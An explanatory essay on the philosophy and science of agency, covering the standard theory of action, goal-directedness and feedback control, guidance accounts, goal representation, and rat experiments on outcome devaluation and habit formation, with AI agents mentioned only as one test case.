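# What makes a system an agent, and whether it can stop being one

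## What is meant by an agent, a goal and a lapse of agency?

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one to which things merely happen. People are agents, and on most views so are dogs and spiders, but philosophers still argue about bacteria, companies and computer programs. "Agency" means the capacity to act, or sometimes the use of that capacity. Philosophers of action have written the most about it, but biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have their own accounts, and the accounts differ widely over how much a system needs to count as an agent. They also bear on the less familiar question of whether an agent can stop being one without ceasing to exist, for example because it works to affect less and less of the world.

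### Doing and happening

When a gust of wind knocks a woman to the ground and she gets up again, getting up is something she does, while the fall happens to her. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), starts from contrasts of this kind and points out how much people rely on them. Anyone who tried to dodge a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball would be making a practical mistake. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, gives pairs in which the outward movement is much the same, such as a wink and a twitch of the eye, or a squirrel jumping off a tree and one being pushed.

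The difference between agents and other things is harder to define. Agents make things happen, but so does the sun when it burns skin, and so does acid when it acts on metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that in this very broad sense, there are agents virtually everywhere. Defining agency as "the capacity to do things" is no better, because it leaves "doing" unexplained.

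In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) distinguished three ways a man might spill coffee. He may do it on purpose. He may empty the cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea, and so spill coffee without meaning to. Or someone else may jog his hand. "He spilled the coffee" is true in all three cases, but only the first two spills are actions. Davidson explained that in the second case the man intentionally empties the cup, and that the emptying and the spilling are one event under two descriptions. On this test, a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally.

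### The standard theory, and its trouble with animals

That test leaves "intentionally" unexplained. What philosophers call the standard theory of action explains it by defining an action as behaviour that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. But Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, and either desire would make sense of his going. Davidson argues that if Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda, the difference can only be that the first desire and belief caused the trip and the second pair did not. Later writers, and eventually Davidson, treated intentions as distinct from desires and beliefs. A person can want clean teeth and know that this takes a dentist, but not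 set out until she intends to go.

It is hard to say what "in the right way" means. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the very movement they would give him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify the right kind of causation. Others have tried, and one popular proposal is to require guidance, meaning that in a real action the desire keeps steering the movement as it happens. The climber's movement fails this condition because his hands would have opened in the same way however sticky the rope was.

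Creatures much simpler than climbers also guide their movements. Harry Frankfurt, who defended the guidance view in 1978, used the example of a spider. As an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and the movements have a purpose for the spider. If guidance is what distinguishes the things an agent does from the things that happen to it, it is not obvious that an agent also needs beliefs and desires.

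Davidson, by contrast, held that acting for a reason requires beliefs, and that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and so the ability to think about thoughts. He assumed that animals lack this ability. It follows that no animal acts intentionally and, given his own test, apparently that no animal acts at all. Few philosophers now accept this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls scepticism about animal agency "moribund". Some opponents think that Davidson asked too much. Helen Steward cites research in which children treat things as agents before they credit anyone with beliefs, which suggests that the ordinary idea of an agent is less demanding than his. Other opponents accept his standard and argue that some animals meet it, as Angelica Kaufmann does in the case of planning by chimpanzees. Davidson's standard also raises problems about humans. Much of what adults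 do from habit involves no deliberation, and if infants are not agents of any sort, it is hard to see how they grow into agents.

These replies work better for the cat than for the bacterium, because hardly anyone wants to say that a bacterium has beliefs. Fulda, a philosopher at Western University in Canada, describes the resulting dilemma. If agency presupposes cognition, bacteria must be either mere automata or full-blown thinkers, and they look like neither. They adapt too well to be automata, and they lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that full-blown thinking requires.

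A defender of the standard theory can answer that it was only ever a theory of intentional agency. That seems fair, but the theory then no longer explains what an agent is. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) makes the related complaint about method that philosophers who begin with human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of anything more basic.

### Minimal, rational and moral agency

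Minimal agency is the least demanding form of agency and requires no reflection, language or moral responsibility. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an influential account of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. They defined a minimal agent as a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. They thought that bacteria qualify. They also tied agency to metabolism, which is much more contentious, but one can use the term without accepting that link.

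A rational agent can also recognise reasons as reasons. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, compares a cat with a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon, sees a large dog and retreats in fright. The child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, thinks that it would be wrong to take what belongs to the friend, and after some thought leaves it. Both give up a pursuit because of something they notice, but only the child weighs one option against another or sees herself as open to criticism. O'Brien still classes both as intentional agents, and looks for the lower limit of that category somewhere above the bee. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that a bee that senses nectar will keep flying at a barrier it cannot pass, whatever the evidence. Such a bee would lack the cat's flexibility.

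Moral agents are those whom others can fairly hold responsible. A dog that chases someone may have a reason, but nobody can ask it to justify itself. Ferrero uses the phrase "full-blooded agency" for the full human form of agency, which includes long-term planning, knowledge of what one is doing and why, and the practice of giving and asking for reasons. A person might lose some of these and keep the rest, so whether someone has stopped being an agent depends on which level of agency is meant.

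### Goals, capacity and lapse

All these levels involve goals. In the undemanding sense, a goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about from different starting points and despite disturbances, and a system with this tendency is goal-directed. Ferrero lists the usual signs of goal-directedness, which are that the system adjusts when it meets an obstacle, persists after a setback, and stops once it reaches the outcome. By this definition, a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released would seem to have a goal, which few people want to accept. One response is to say more about which adjustments count. Another is to require a goal representation, an internal state that stands for the outcome and helps to produce the behaviour because it stands for that outcome. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, take a third approach and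 treat goals as passing attractors, patterns towards which an organism's sensing and moving settle for a while, within the larger process by which it maintains itself.

Some goals have no end point. Someone out for a stroll succeeds at strolling with each step. Staying healthy is another such goal, and a system with a goal like this may have nothing to do for long stretches, as long as nothing disturbs the condition it is maintaining. Ferrero adds that an agent can pursue a goal by letting a process continue without intervening. A sailor with a fair wind who only watches, ready to correct the course, is still acting, despite looking idle to an onlooker.

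This is why the difference between having the capacity to act and exercising it matters. On Ferrero's view, a person who is unconscious for an hour is still an agent because she keeps the capacity throughout, even though she isn't exercising it. If somebody seizes her arm and lifts it, she is not the agent of that movement, but she is still the kind of thing that is an agent. In odd cases, a person can even exercise the capacity while asleep. A lecturer who stays away from a department party in protest can carry out the protest by sleeping through it.

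A lapse of agency is the temporary or permanent loss of whatever made the system an agent. This definition is hard to apply because the accounts disagree about what makes a system an agent. If it is a standing ability, a long coma may leave it intact or destroy it, depending on the damage. If it is an activity that has to keep going, such as metabolism, an interruption alone might count as a lapse.

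The accounts also differ on whether agency has a threshold or comes in degrees. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) clearly takes the threshold view. It identifies one essential property, which a system either has or lacks: the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, to work out what would happen if it acted in a certain way. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, refers to conditions under which agency is "enhanced or diminished", which makes sense only if there can be more or less of it. One can hold both views, since agency could vary in degree and still be lost entirely. Someone who does so will expect most losses to reduce a system's agency without ending it, and will need a further argument to show that a particular loss has ended it.

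### Seven test cases

The same few examples are useful for testing all the accounts.

- A rolling rock reaches the foot of the hill, but nothing in it corrects its course, and it is the standard example of something that is not an agent.
- A thermostat runs a control loop, a cycle of measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target value and acting to reduce the difference.
- A bacterium swims towards food and keeps itself alive, all without a brain.
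- A rat presses a lever and gets food, and it may do so because it wants the food and expects the lever to deliver it, or simply out of habit.
- A person, awake and in good health, has everything that any of the accounts asks for.
- A company makes decisions according to its own rules, which raises the question whether it has beliefs and aims over and above those of its members.
- An AI agent, here a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps with the help of software tools, pursues goals that somebody else has usually set and has no body to keep alive.

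Accounts of agency already conflict on the last case. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it, does not obviously rule the case out. Barandiaran and colleagues, who require metabolism for agency, concluded in 2009 that artificial systems lacked even minimal agency.

### Three ways for concern to shrink

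A system's range of concern is the span of space, time and states that it works to affect. The claim that an agent's concerns are "shrinking" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

A woman who runs a bakery, studies Italian and looks after an orchard might start getting less done in one of three ways. She might give up some of her goals, selling the bakery and dropping the Italian, but tend the orchard as carefully as ever and plant trees that will not bear fruit for ten years. She might keep all three pursuits but limit her goals to what is near in space and time, thinking only of today's bread, today's page of grammar and the tree by the back door. Or she might keep the same goals, including her ten-year plan for the orchard, but pursue them more weakly, going back indoors whenever it looks like rain. In the first two cases her range of concern has contracted. In the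 third it is unchanged, but her strength of pursuit (how reliably and with how much effort she works for a given goal) has dropped. A neighbour who noticed only that she was getting less done could not tell which of these had happened.

The effect of these changes can vary between accounts of agency, because each account makes agency depend on something different. On the standard theory, one desire paired with one belief is enough for an action, so the woman could lose all but one of her goals and still be an agent. How distant the goal is makes no difference either, since Larry's haircut is as good an example as any. A weak desire is also enough, provided that it still moves her. Full-blooded agency includes planning over long periods, so the second change affects it more. Someone who can no longer plan past this afternoon has lost part of it, even if she is busy every minute. If agency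 requires persistence despite disturbance, weak pursuit threatens it, because a system that gives way to every obstacle hardly differs in that respect from the rock. If agency depends on self-maintenance, which goals are lost matters more than how many, so an organism that stops looking for food is in a different position from one that stops exploring.

The bacterium's concerns never extended beyond its immediate surroundings and the near future. Anyone who accepts it as an agent therefore cannot say that a narrow range of concerns is enough by itself to disqualify a system. But if the concerns of the woman with the orchard shrank to something like the bacterium's, she might still be an agent of some kind, though no longer the kind she had been.

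## Is goal-directed behaviour enough to make something an agent?

Requiring beliefs and desires would rule out bacteria, so one might instead judge a system by its behaviour alone. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, tried this in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The idea came from Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and a target.

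### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues studied an object's inputs and outputs and ignored its internal structure. They called its behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal, for them, was a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully. A clock does not, whatever its maker intended, because its orderly running is not directed towards any such condition.

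They then reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error governs what the object does next. They were not quite consistent, because they wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but also gave a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without it. The strike is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. Still, the definition has the large merit of explaining behaviour by an error that exists now. Talk of purposes had a bad name because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one.

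The simplest example is a thermostat, though the 1943 paper does not mention one. A thermostat might run a combined heater and cooler in a well-insulated room, with a target of 20°C. Every ten minutes it measures the temperature, subtracts the reading from 20 to get the error, and changes the room's temperature by half that error. Just before the half-hour reading, which would have been 19.5°C, somebody briefly opens a window and lets in cold air.

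| Minutes | Reading | Error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16°C | 4° | warm by 2° |
| 10 | 18°C | 2° | warm by 1° |
| 20 | 19°C | 1° | warm by 0.5° |
| 30 | 17°C | 3° | warm by 1.5° |
| 40 | 18.5°C | 1.5° | warm by 0.75° |

The thermostat has no information about windows. It makes up for the cold air because the cold air changes the error.

Whether the error shrinks depends on the size of the response. If the response is *k* times the error, each cycle multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. Here *k* is 0.5, so the error halves every time. If *k* were 2.5, each cycle would multiply it by −1.5. An error of 4° would become −6°, then 9°, then −13.5°, and the room would swing ever further between hot and cold. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest,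 but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as it gets closer, until the water spills. They suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback.

Rosenblueth and colleagues were defining purpose, so anyone who wants to use their definition for agency has to add that whatever has a purpose in this sense also acts. With that addition, the thermostat, the bacterium, the rat and the person are all agents, but the rolling rock is not. A company that compares its sales with a target and adjusts its prices would also be an agent, as would an AI system that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. Rosenblueth and colleagues did distinguish an amoeba, which only follows whatever it is reacting to, from a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be. But they saw the cat's prediction as a more elaborate form of purposeful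 behaviour, and they knew of no qualitative difference between organisms and machines that would call for separate methods of study.

### The same end by different routes

Because feedback is a particular kind of mechanism, later writers looked for a pattern in behaviour that would not depend on how the system worked inside. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff described a pattern in which, had the circumstances been different, within limits, the system would have responded differently and still produced the same outcome. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, and later the biologist Daniel McShea, used two marks, plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points or by different paths) and persistence (getting back on course after a disturbance). Together these make up the undemanding sense of "goal". The thermostat has both, since it would also have brought the room to 20°C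 from 26°C, and it recovered from the open window.

Nagel's example was the water content of the blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. Suppes's (1980) *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* explains why Nagel preferred this approach to its rivals. Modelling all goals on human intentions is difficult to apply to protozoa and plants. Treating a goal as something like an internal computer program also has a problem, because people call behaviour goal-directed without being able to inspect the program.

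*Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) uses the dung beetle as an animal example. The beetle has to get its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it, and it keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. It steers by polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

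### The marble in the bowl

The marble in the bowl also passes the test, because it rolls back after a nudge. A pendulum that comes to rest passes too, as does almost anything else that settles into a steady state. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel also saw the problem and conceded that a concept that covers nearly every process is superfluous.

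Nagel tried to avoid this problem by requiring that the variables governing the behaviour be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment leaves the others free. Bedau rejects six conditions, most of them attempts to make this precise, largely by describing modified pendulums that meet them without having a goal. A pendulum has two independent variables if its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Placing a magnet under a steel bob add a second independent restoring force, since magnetism and gravity both pull the bob back. Requiring the restoring forces to work together rules out the magnet, but it also rules out the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other. Nagel's last version required the balance between disturbance and correction to come from the way the system is built, as in a steam engine, where disconnecting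 the governor destroys the balance. Smashing the bowl also destroys the balance, so this condition doesn't exclude it. Bedau argues that complexity isn't enough either, using a system of two coupled pendulums, a balloon, an electromagnet, and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no more of a goal than a simple pendulum.

The 1943 paper suggests a reply. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy, and the marble gets its energy from whoever displaced it. However, they classed a bird's soaring flight as passive by the same rule, and the rule does not exclude Bedau's contraption at the stage when it has its own battery.

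A better reply is that nothing in the bowl measures an error. In the thermostat, a sensor registers the difference between the actual and set temperatures and a separate unit supplies the heat, so one could disconnect the sensor and leave the heater working. In the bowl, the slope alone returns the marble to the bottom. Bedau's pendulums also have no part that registers how far the bob has swung. If he had added one and wired it to a motor, many people would have called the result goal-directed. The marble therefore seems to be a counterexample to accounts that require only persistence and plasticity, but not to those that require a control loop. However, finding the sensor requires looking inside the system, which a purely behavioural account was supposed to make unnecessary.

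Bedau's own answer is that the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because it benefits nothing that has interests of its own. A plant has such interests, but the whirlpool in a draining bath does not, even though it needs a steady supply of water to continue. If the same marble and bowl were an animal's organ of balance, the marble's return to the bottom would be part of a goal-directed system, although its physics would be unchanged. This handles the marble well, but Bedau grants that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would take a theory of value. It is also not clear what he should say about people who work hard at something that benefits neither them nor anyone else, since they certainly seem to have a goal.

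### Missing goals and surplus goals

A goal in the 1943 sense is a relation to another object, but that object may not exist. Taylor raised this objection in 1950 in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, using the example of the search for the Holy Grail. If there is no Grail, King Arthur's knights cannot become correlated with it or receive signals from it. Israel Scheffler returned to the difficulty in 1959, arguing that a cat crouching at a mousehole is hunting even if there is no mouse behind it.

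It helps to define goals as conditions instead of objects. The thermostat works even though nothing in the cold room is at 20°C, because its target is a setting on the device. The cat's goal can be explained by what it would do, since it would pounce if a mouse came out, or by its past, since waiting at holes has produced mice before. Neither kind of explanation helps much with the knights. Perhaps a knight would stop searching if he found the Grail, but nobody has ever found it, and the only obvious explanation of why he would stop there and not at some other cup is that he has an idea of what he is looking for. This is one reason to require that an agent represent its goal, and psychologists have tested whether rats do.

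An observer can also find too many goals in a system's behaviour. Taylor thought a torpedo should count as aimed at destroying the ship, not at the ship itself. In an example of Christopher Boorse's, a bird that eats insects keeps itself alive, but also helps its species and its genes survive and helps keep the insect population in balance. All of these outcomes fit what the bird does.

The usual way to tell which of several possible goals a system has is to change the circumstances until those goals would lead to different behaviour. If a bird stops eating when it is full, however many insects remain, it is not working to keep their numbers down. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor, the device will start cooling a room that is already too cold, so it keeps the sensor's temperature steady and affects the room's only as a result. But tampering with the wire between the sensor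 and the rest of the device would show that it keeps the signal steady, whatever the sensor's temperature. Taken this far, the method replaces every goal outside the system with a signal inside it. To count the room's temperature as the goal, one has to say why the room matters. One possible reason is that the people who installed the thermostat wanted a warm room, but this kind of reason is not available for a bacterium, which nobody installed.

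### Whose movement is it?

Even if a definition of goal-directedness survives these objections, meeting it may not be enough for agency. A person's pupils widen in dim light to let in more light, and narrow in bright light. This is goal-directed by any of the tests above, but it is not something the person does. The same is true of the way her body regulates the water in her blood. The body has many control loops like these, and nobody regards what most of them do as the person's own actions.

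Frankfurt used the example of the pupils in his 1978 paper. He called behaviour purposive when it adjusts to make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course, which is roughly what Nagel called persistence. For a movement to be an action, he also required that the agent guide it, and not just a mechanism inside the agent. Like the sailor with a fair wind, a driver who lets his car coast downhill is still guiding it if he is ready and able to correct it.

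Frankfurt used the example of a spider to argue that action does not require a human mind. If a boy ties strings to a spider's legs and pulls them through the motions of walking, the spider is not walking. Frankfurt thought that people draw the same contrast between acting and being moved in their own case, so an explanation of it could not appeal to abilities that spiders lack. Others have developed Frankfurt's idea of guidance to cover people's habitual and automatic actions. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents guidance as an alternative to theories on which mental states cause actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds problems with the versions proposed so far. It favours another of Frankfurt's claims, that actions and mere movements differ inherently, and draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe for an account of the difference.

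If an agent must guide its own behaviour, the spider, the rat and the person are agents and the rock is not. A thermostat's behaviour is purposive by Frankfurt's definition, but nothing except its mechanism seems to guide it. The bacterium, the company and the AI agent are harder to classify, because we first have to know whether the whole system guides its behaviour or only the mechanisms within it do. Frankfurt's account doesn't settle this, because it defines action as movement guided by the agent, which assumes we already know what an agent is.

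Tyler Burge tries to say more in his account of primitive agency (2009; *The Origins of Objectivity*, 2010), which Pollon discusses at length in *Agency in the Natural World* (2019). Burge starts from examples such as eating, swimming, navigating and mating, which serve an animal's needs and which he takes to be active by nature. He proposes that they are all "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" and come from its central capacities for behaviour, not purely from its subsystems. When a paramecium, a single-celled animal, turns so that its gullet faces food, the whole animal is eating. Proteins also pass through its membrane, but that is not something the animal does. Burge allows for an intermediate class, which includes shivering, sneezing and a deer's freezing in the headlights. These are behaviour of the whole animal, but they are passive because they do not normally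 come from its central capacities.

On Burge's account, paramecia, amoebas, rats and people are all primitive agents. Bacteria presumably are too, if their swimming is as active as a paramecium's. Thermostats, companies and AI agents do not qualify in their current form, since none is an organism with an animal's needs.

Pollon objects that nobody can find the central capacities. In large animals Burge identifies them roughly with the central nervous system, but that system also controls shivering, through the hypothalamus, and sneezing, through the medulla. The nearest equivalent in a paramecium is the nucleus, which helps regulate practically everything in the cell. Control in such cells is spread out. The membrane and the internal skeleton do much to control swimming, the nucleus has a larger role in reproduction, and all of them also contribute to processes that Burge does not count as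 actions. One could narrow the central capacities in large animals to the cerebral hemispheres, where planning and perception mostly take place. This would separate swimming from sneezing, but it would make agency depend on mental representation, which Burge wanted to avoid.

Burge wrote, "I doubt that there is an independent criterion for whole-individual agency", and he relied on his examples as much as on his formula. Pollon replies that if an account can always fall back on its examples, no finding could refute it, and it is therefore trivial. That seems too harsh, since plenty of useful concepts rest on clear examples and have no exact definition. But the examples are little help with systems that do not resemble them, and those are the cases where we need an account of agency.

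### Guidance without a guide

Babcock and McShea come close to explaining, without mentioning an agent, what it is for a whole system to guide its movements. They borrow a weak notion of control, on which one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second. They then define agency as control of a system by parts of itself, with larger structures directing smaller ones inside them. Someone carried out to sea by a rip current is, as far as that movement goes, like a falling rock. Someone who swims out to get away from noisy children is an agent, because a want directs her, and that want is a state of her own brain. Babcock and McShea count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed. But it is hardly an agent at all, since it controls no part of itself, so on their account goal-directed behaviour is not enough for agency.

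Babcock and McShea's definition is not circular, but it has odd results. It makes a hurricane an agent to some degree, because the hurricane's rotation directs the formation of its eye. It also implies that a bacterium has more agency when there is no food gradient to follow, and that a beetle gains agency when an experimenter covers its eyes. Babcock and McShea accept all of this, and add that complete agency would be bad for an organism, since a bacterium that nothing directs eventually starves. But the beetle has arguably become worse at acting, not more of an agent. The definition also fails to distinguish the adjustment of a person's pupils from her swimming. The loop that adjusts her pupils is inside her, and on this view every such loop adds a little to her agency.

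*Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* addresses the same gap in the standard theory, the question of how movements caused by an agent's mental states can count as something the whole agent does. It gives a normative account of what self-moving agents are. Such an account needs standards that apply to the creature as a whole, and for simple organisms these most likely come from what they need to stay alive.

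Pollon's own proposal suggests a way to avoid such standards, or at least postpone them. He studied the behaviour of two small organisms, a single-celled alga called *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia*. Each moves towards the best place overall given several needs that often compete, rather than simply responding to one feature of its surroundings. Pollon takes this kind of movement to be the basic form of agency, but that view doesn't easily account for actions like winking, which people don't do to change their location.

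But we can keep the requirement that a system make trade-offs without also requiring that it travel. A movement would then belong to the whole system to the extent that it depends on the system's other pursuits as well as on the error it corrects. A spider crossing a table will stop for a threat or turn aside for prey, whereas a person's pupils adjust to the light in a way that depends little on what else the person is trying to do. The distinction is not sharp, because fear also widens the pupils, but it is roughly right. A thermostat has only one loop, so it has nothing to balance, and whatever the loop does is what the system does. A company can weigh its pursuits against each other, and so can an AI agent that has more than one task.

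None of this mentions an agent, but it assumes we know which loops belong to the same system. Babcock and McShea meet a similar difficulty with ants, where for many purposes the colony may be the agent and the single ant a part of it. The difficulty arises even with thermostats. A heater set to 22°C and an air conditioner set to 18°C in the same room will work against each other. Whether they are one system that balances its needs badly or two systems interfering with each other depends on where we draw the boundary, which neither control loop determines.

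## Does an agent have to represent its goals?

The knights' search for the Grail is hard to explain unless they have some idea of what they are looking for. Some philosophers and psychologists think that every agent must represent its goals in this way, and that a system that doesn't represent them does not act at all.

### Meaning that makes a difference

The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a requirement close to this in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999). He thought a creature could think and move without being an agent, because its thoughts might have nothing to do with its movements. "The thinking must explain the doing," he wrote, meaning that what the thoughts are about must explain the movements. Dretske's best-known illustration is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

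Thermostats fail this test. In many older ones, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and starts the furnace. The bend indicates that the room is cold, but it closes the switch only because it moves the end of the strip into place. The strip is connected to the switch because an engineer knew how such strips behave in the cold and wanted a warm room. What the bend indicates therefore helps explain the connection, but only through the engineer's thoughts.

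Dretske's plant is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower that turns from red to white partway through the summer, when the hummingbirds leave and hawkmoths, which prefer pale flowers, take over pollination. Suppose an internal state of the plant tracks the season and triggers the change. It has this effect because, among the plant's ancestors, those that changed colour at the right time left more offspring. But nothing that happened to this plant gave the state its effect, and the plant would turn white on schedule even in a summer with no moths.

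A bird eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids anything with the same markings. A brain state that responds to those markings now stops the bird from pecking, and it acquired this effect because the markings went with poison in the bird's own experience. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain what the bird does. For Dretske this is where agency begins, so in effect he makes agency depend on learning.

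This has awkward consequences. If one bird learned to avoid the butterflies and another with an identical brain hatched that way, only the first would be acting when it avoided them. A spider that walks by instinct would not be acting either, even though it guides its own legs. The test may also be too easy for machines to pass. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin starts from Dretske's theory because it is abstract enough to apply to machines, but finds that it counts too many of them as agents. A program that has learned to label photographs passes because it produces particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Butlin thinks an agent must also be sensitive to what its outputs lead to, as systems trained by reinforcement learning are.

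The bird may not meet that extra condition either. The state in its brain represents something about the butterfly in front of it, but need not represent an outcome. To show that an animal represents a goal, we have to show that its behaviour depends on what it expects that behaviour to achieve.

### Testing rats for beliefs and desires

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990) that an animal's behaviour warrants an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if it depends on a belief that the behaviour causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome, and is rational in light of both. This version of the standard theory of action can be tested on a rat. The experimenter tests for the desire by changing how much the outcome is worth to the rat, and for the belief by changing what the behaviour causes.

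The test for the desire is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Dickinson introduced in 1981. It has three stages.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some of the pellets and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few repetitions it eats far fewer of them. Rats in a control group get the same pellets and the same injections, but at separate times, so they go on liking the pellets.
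3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

The lever must deliver no pellets in the last stage, because otherwise the rat could learn on the spot that pressing now leads to something nasty. Illness has also never followed pressing, so a rat that presses less than the controls must be combining two things it learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are bad. Adams and Dickinson found that the rats with the aversion did press less. If past rewards had only strengthened a tendency to press at the sight of the lever, the illness should have made no difference.

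The belief is the target of the contingency degradation test. Suppose that a rat gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses, and never otherwise. A common measure of contingency is

ΔP = P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press),

which here is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. The experimenter then begins to deliver free pellets in 5% of the seconds without a press. A press is followed by a pellet exactly as often as before, but ΔP is now zero, because the rat would do just as well by sitting still. A rat that had learned only that pellets tend to follow presses would have no reason to change, but rats in this situation press much less. To make sure that the free food hasn't simply filled or distracted them, experimenters can use a different food from the one that the lever delivers, and pressing then falls less.

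Experimenters can even make the behaviour prevent the outcome, an arrangement called an omission schedule. Heyes and Dickinson used this to argue that running up to food may involve no belief about what running achieves, even though it looks purposeful. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept chasing a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they approached and came towards them twice as fast as they backed away. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got the food about 30% of the time, which might be often enough to sustain a belief that approaching food works.

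Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with the record of a single pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. From then on, each peck cancelled the food. As the signal stopped predicting food, the pecking died away, but then the food returned and the bird started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Each time, the bird resumed pecking because not pecking had brought food, and no sensible belief about what pecking achieves would have that effect.

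A failed test is harder to interpret. Rats that have learned to work for sucrose solution while hungry do not change their behaviour when they are made thirsty instead, unless they have already tried the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that no desire was involved. Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single result is decisive, but they point out that people see beliefs and desires everywhere so readily that the practical difficulty is ruling them out at all.

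The tests also classify individual behaviours, not whole animals. The same rat may pass when it presses a lever and fail when it runs to a food bowl, so one failure does not rule the rat out as an agent.

### What practice does

In 1982 Adams reported that rats' lever pressing can stop passing the devaluation test after more training. He let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing and others 500, then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets. The aversion reduced pressing among the rats that had earned 100 rewards but made no detectable difference among those that had earned 500. Psychologists call behaviour like this a habit, meaning that the situation triggers it whether or not the animal still values the outcome.

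Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because the rat loses track of the connection between pressing and food, not because of the amount of practice itself. A well-trained rat presses at a high and steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it presses more or less than usual. He pointed out that habits also develop after little training if the rate of reward hardly depends on the rate of pressing, as with a lever that delivers food at most once a minute, however often the rat presses. Having two responses to choose between also seems to matter, since rats with that choice stay sensitive to the outcome even after long training.

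The same result has been surprisingly difficult to get in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 volunteers to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The one-day group cut back on pressing for that snack, but the three-day group did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, two of which closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

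In one experiment, 74 students in Cambridge learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. Those with more practice were no worse at leaving the pedal for that wrist alone.

Another attempt, with 51 people in the Netherlands, used M&Ms and popcorn. Participants who trained for one day had pressed about 2,100 times on average by the end of training, and those who trained for three days about 11,400 times. After they had eaten their fill of one snack, the experimenters compared their presses per second with the rate at the end of training.

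| Group | Change for the snack they still wanted | Change for the other snack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
| Three days | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

The gap was practically the same in the three-day group, though it should have been smaller if the extra 9,000 presses had created a habit. The only hint of an effect was that the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to.

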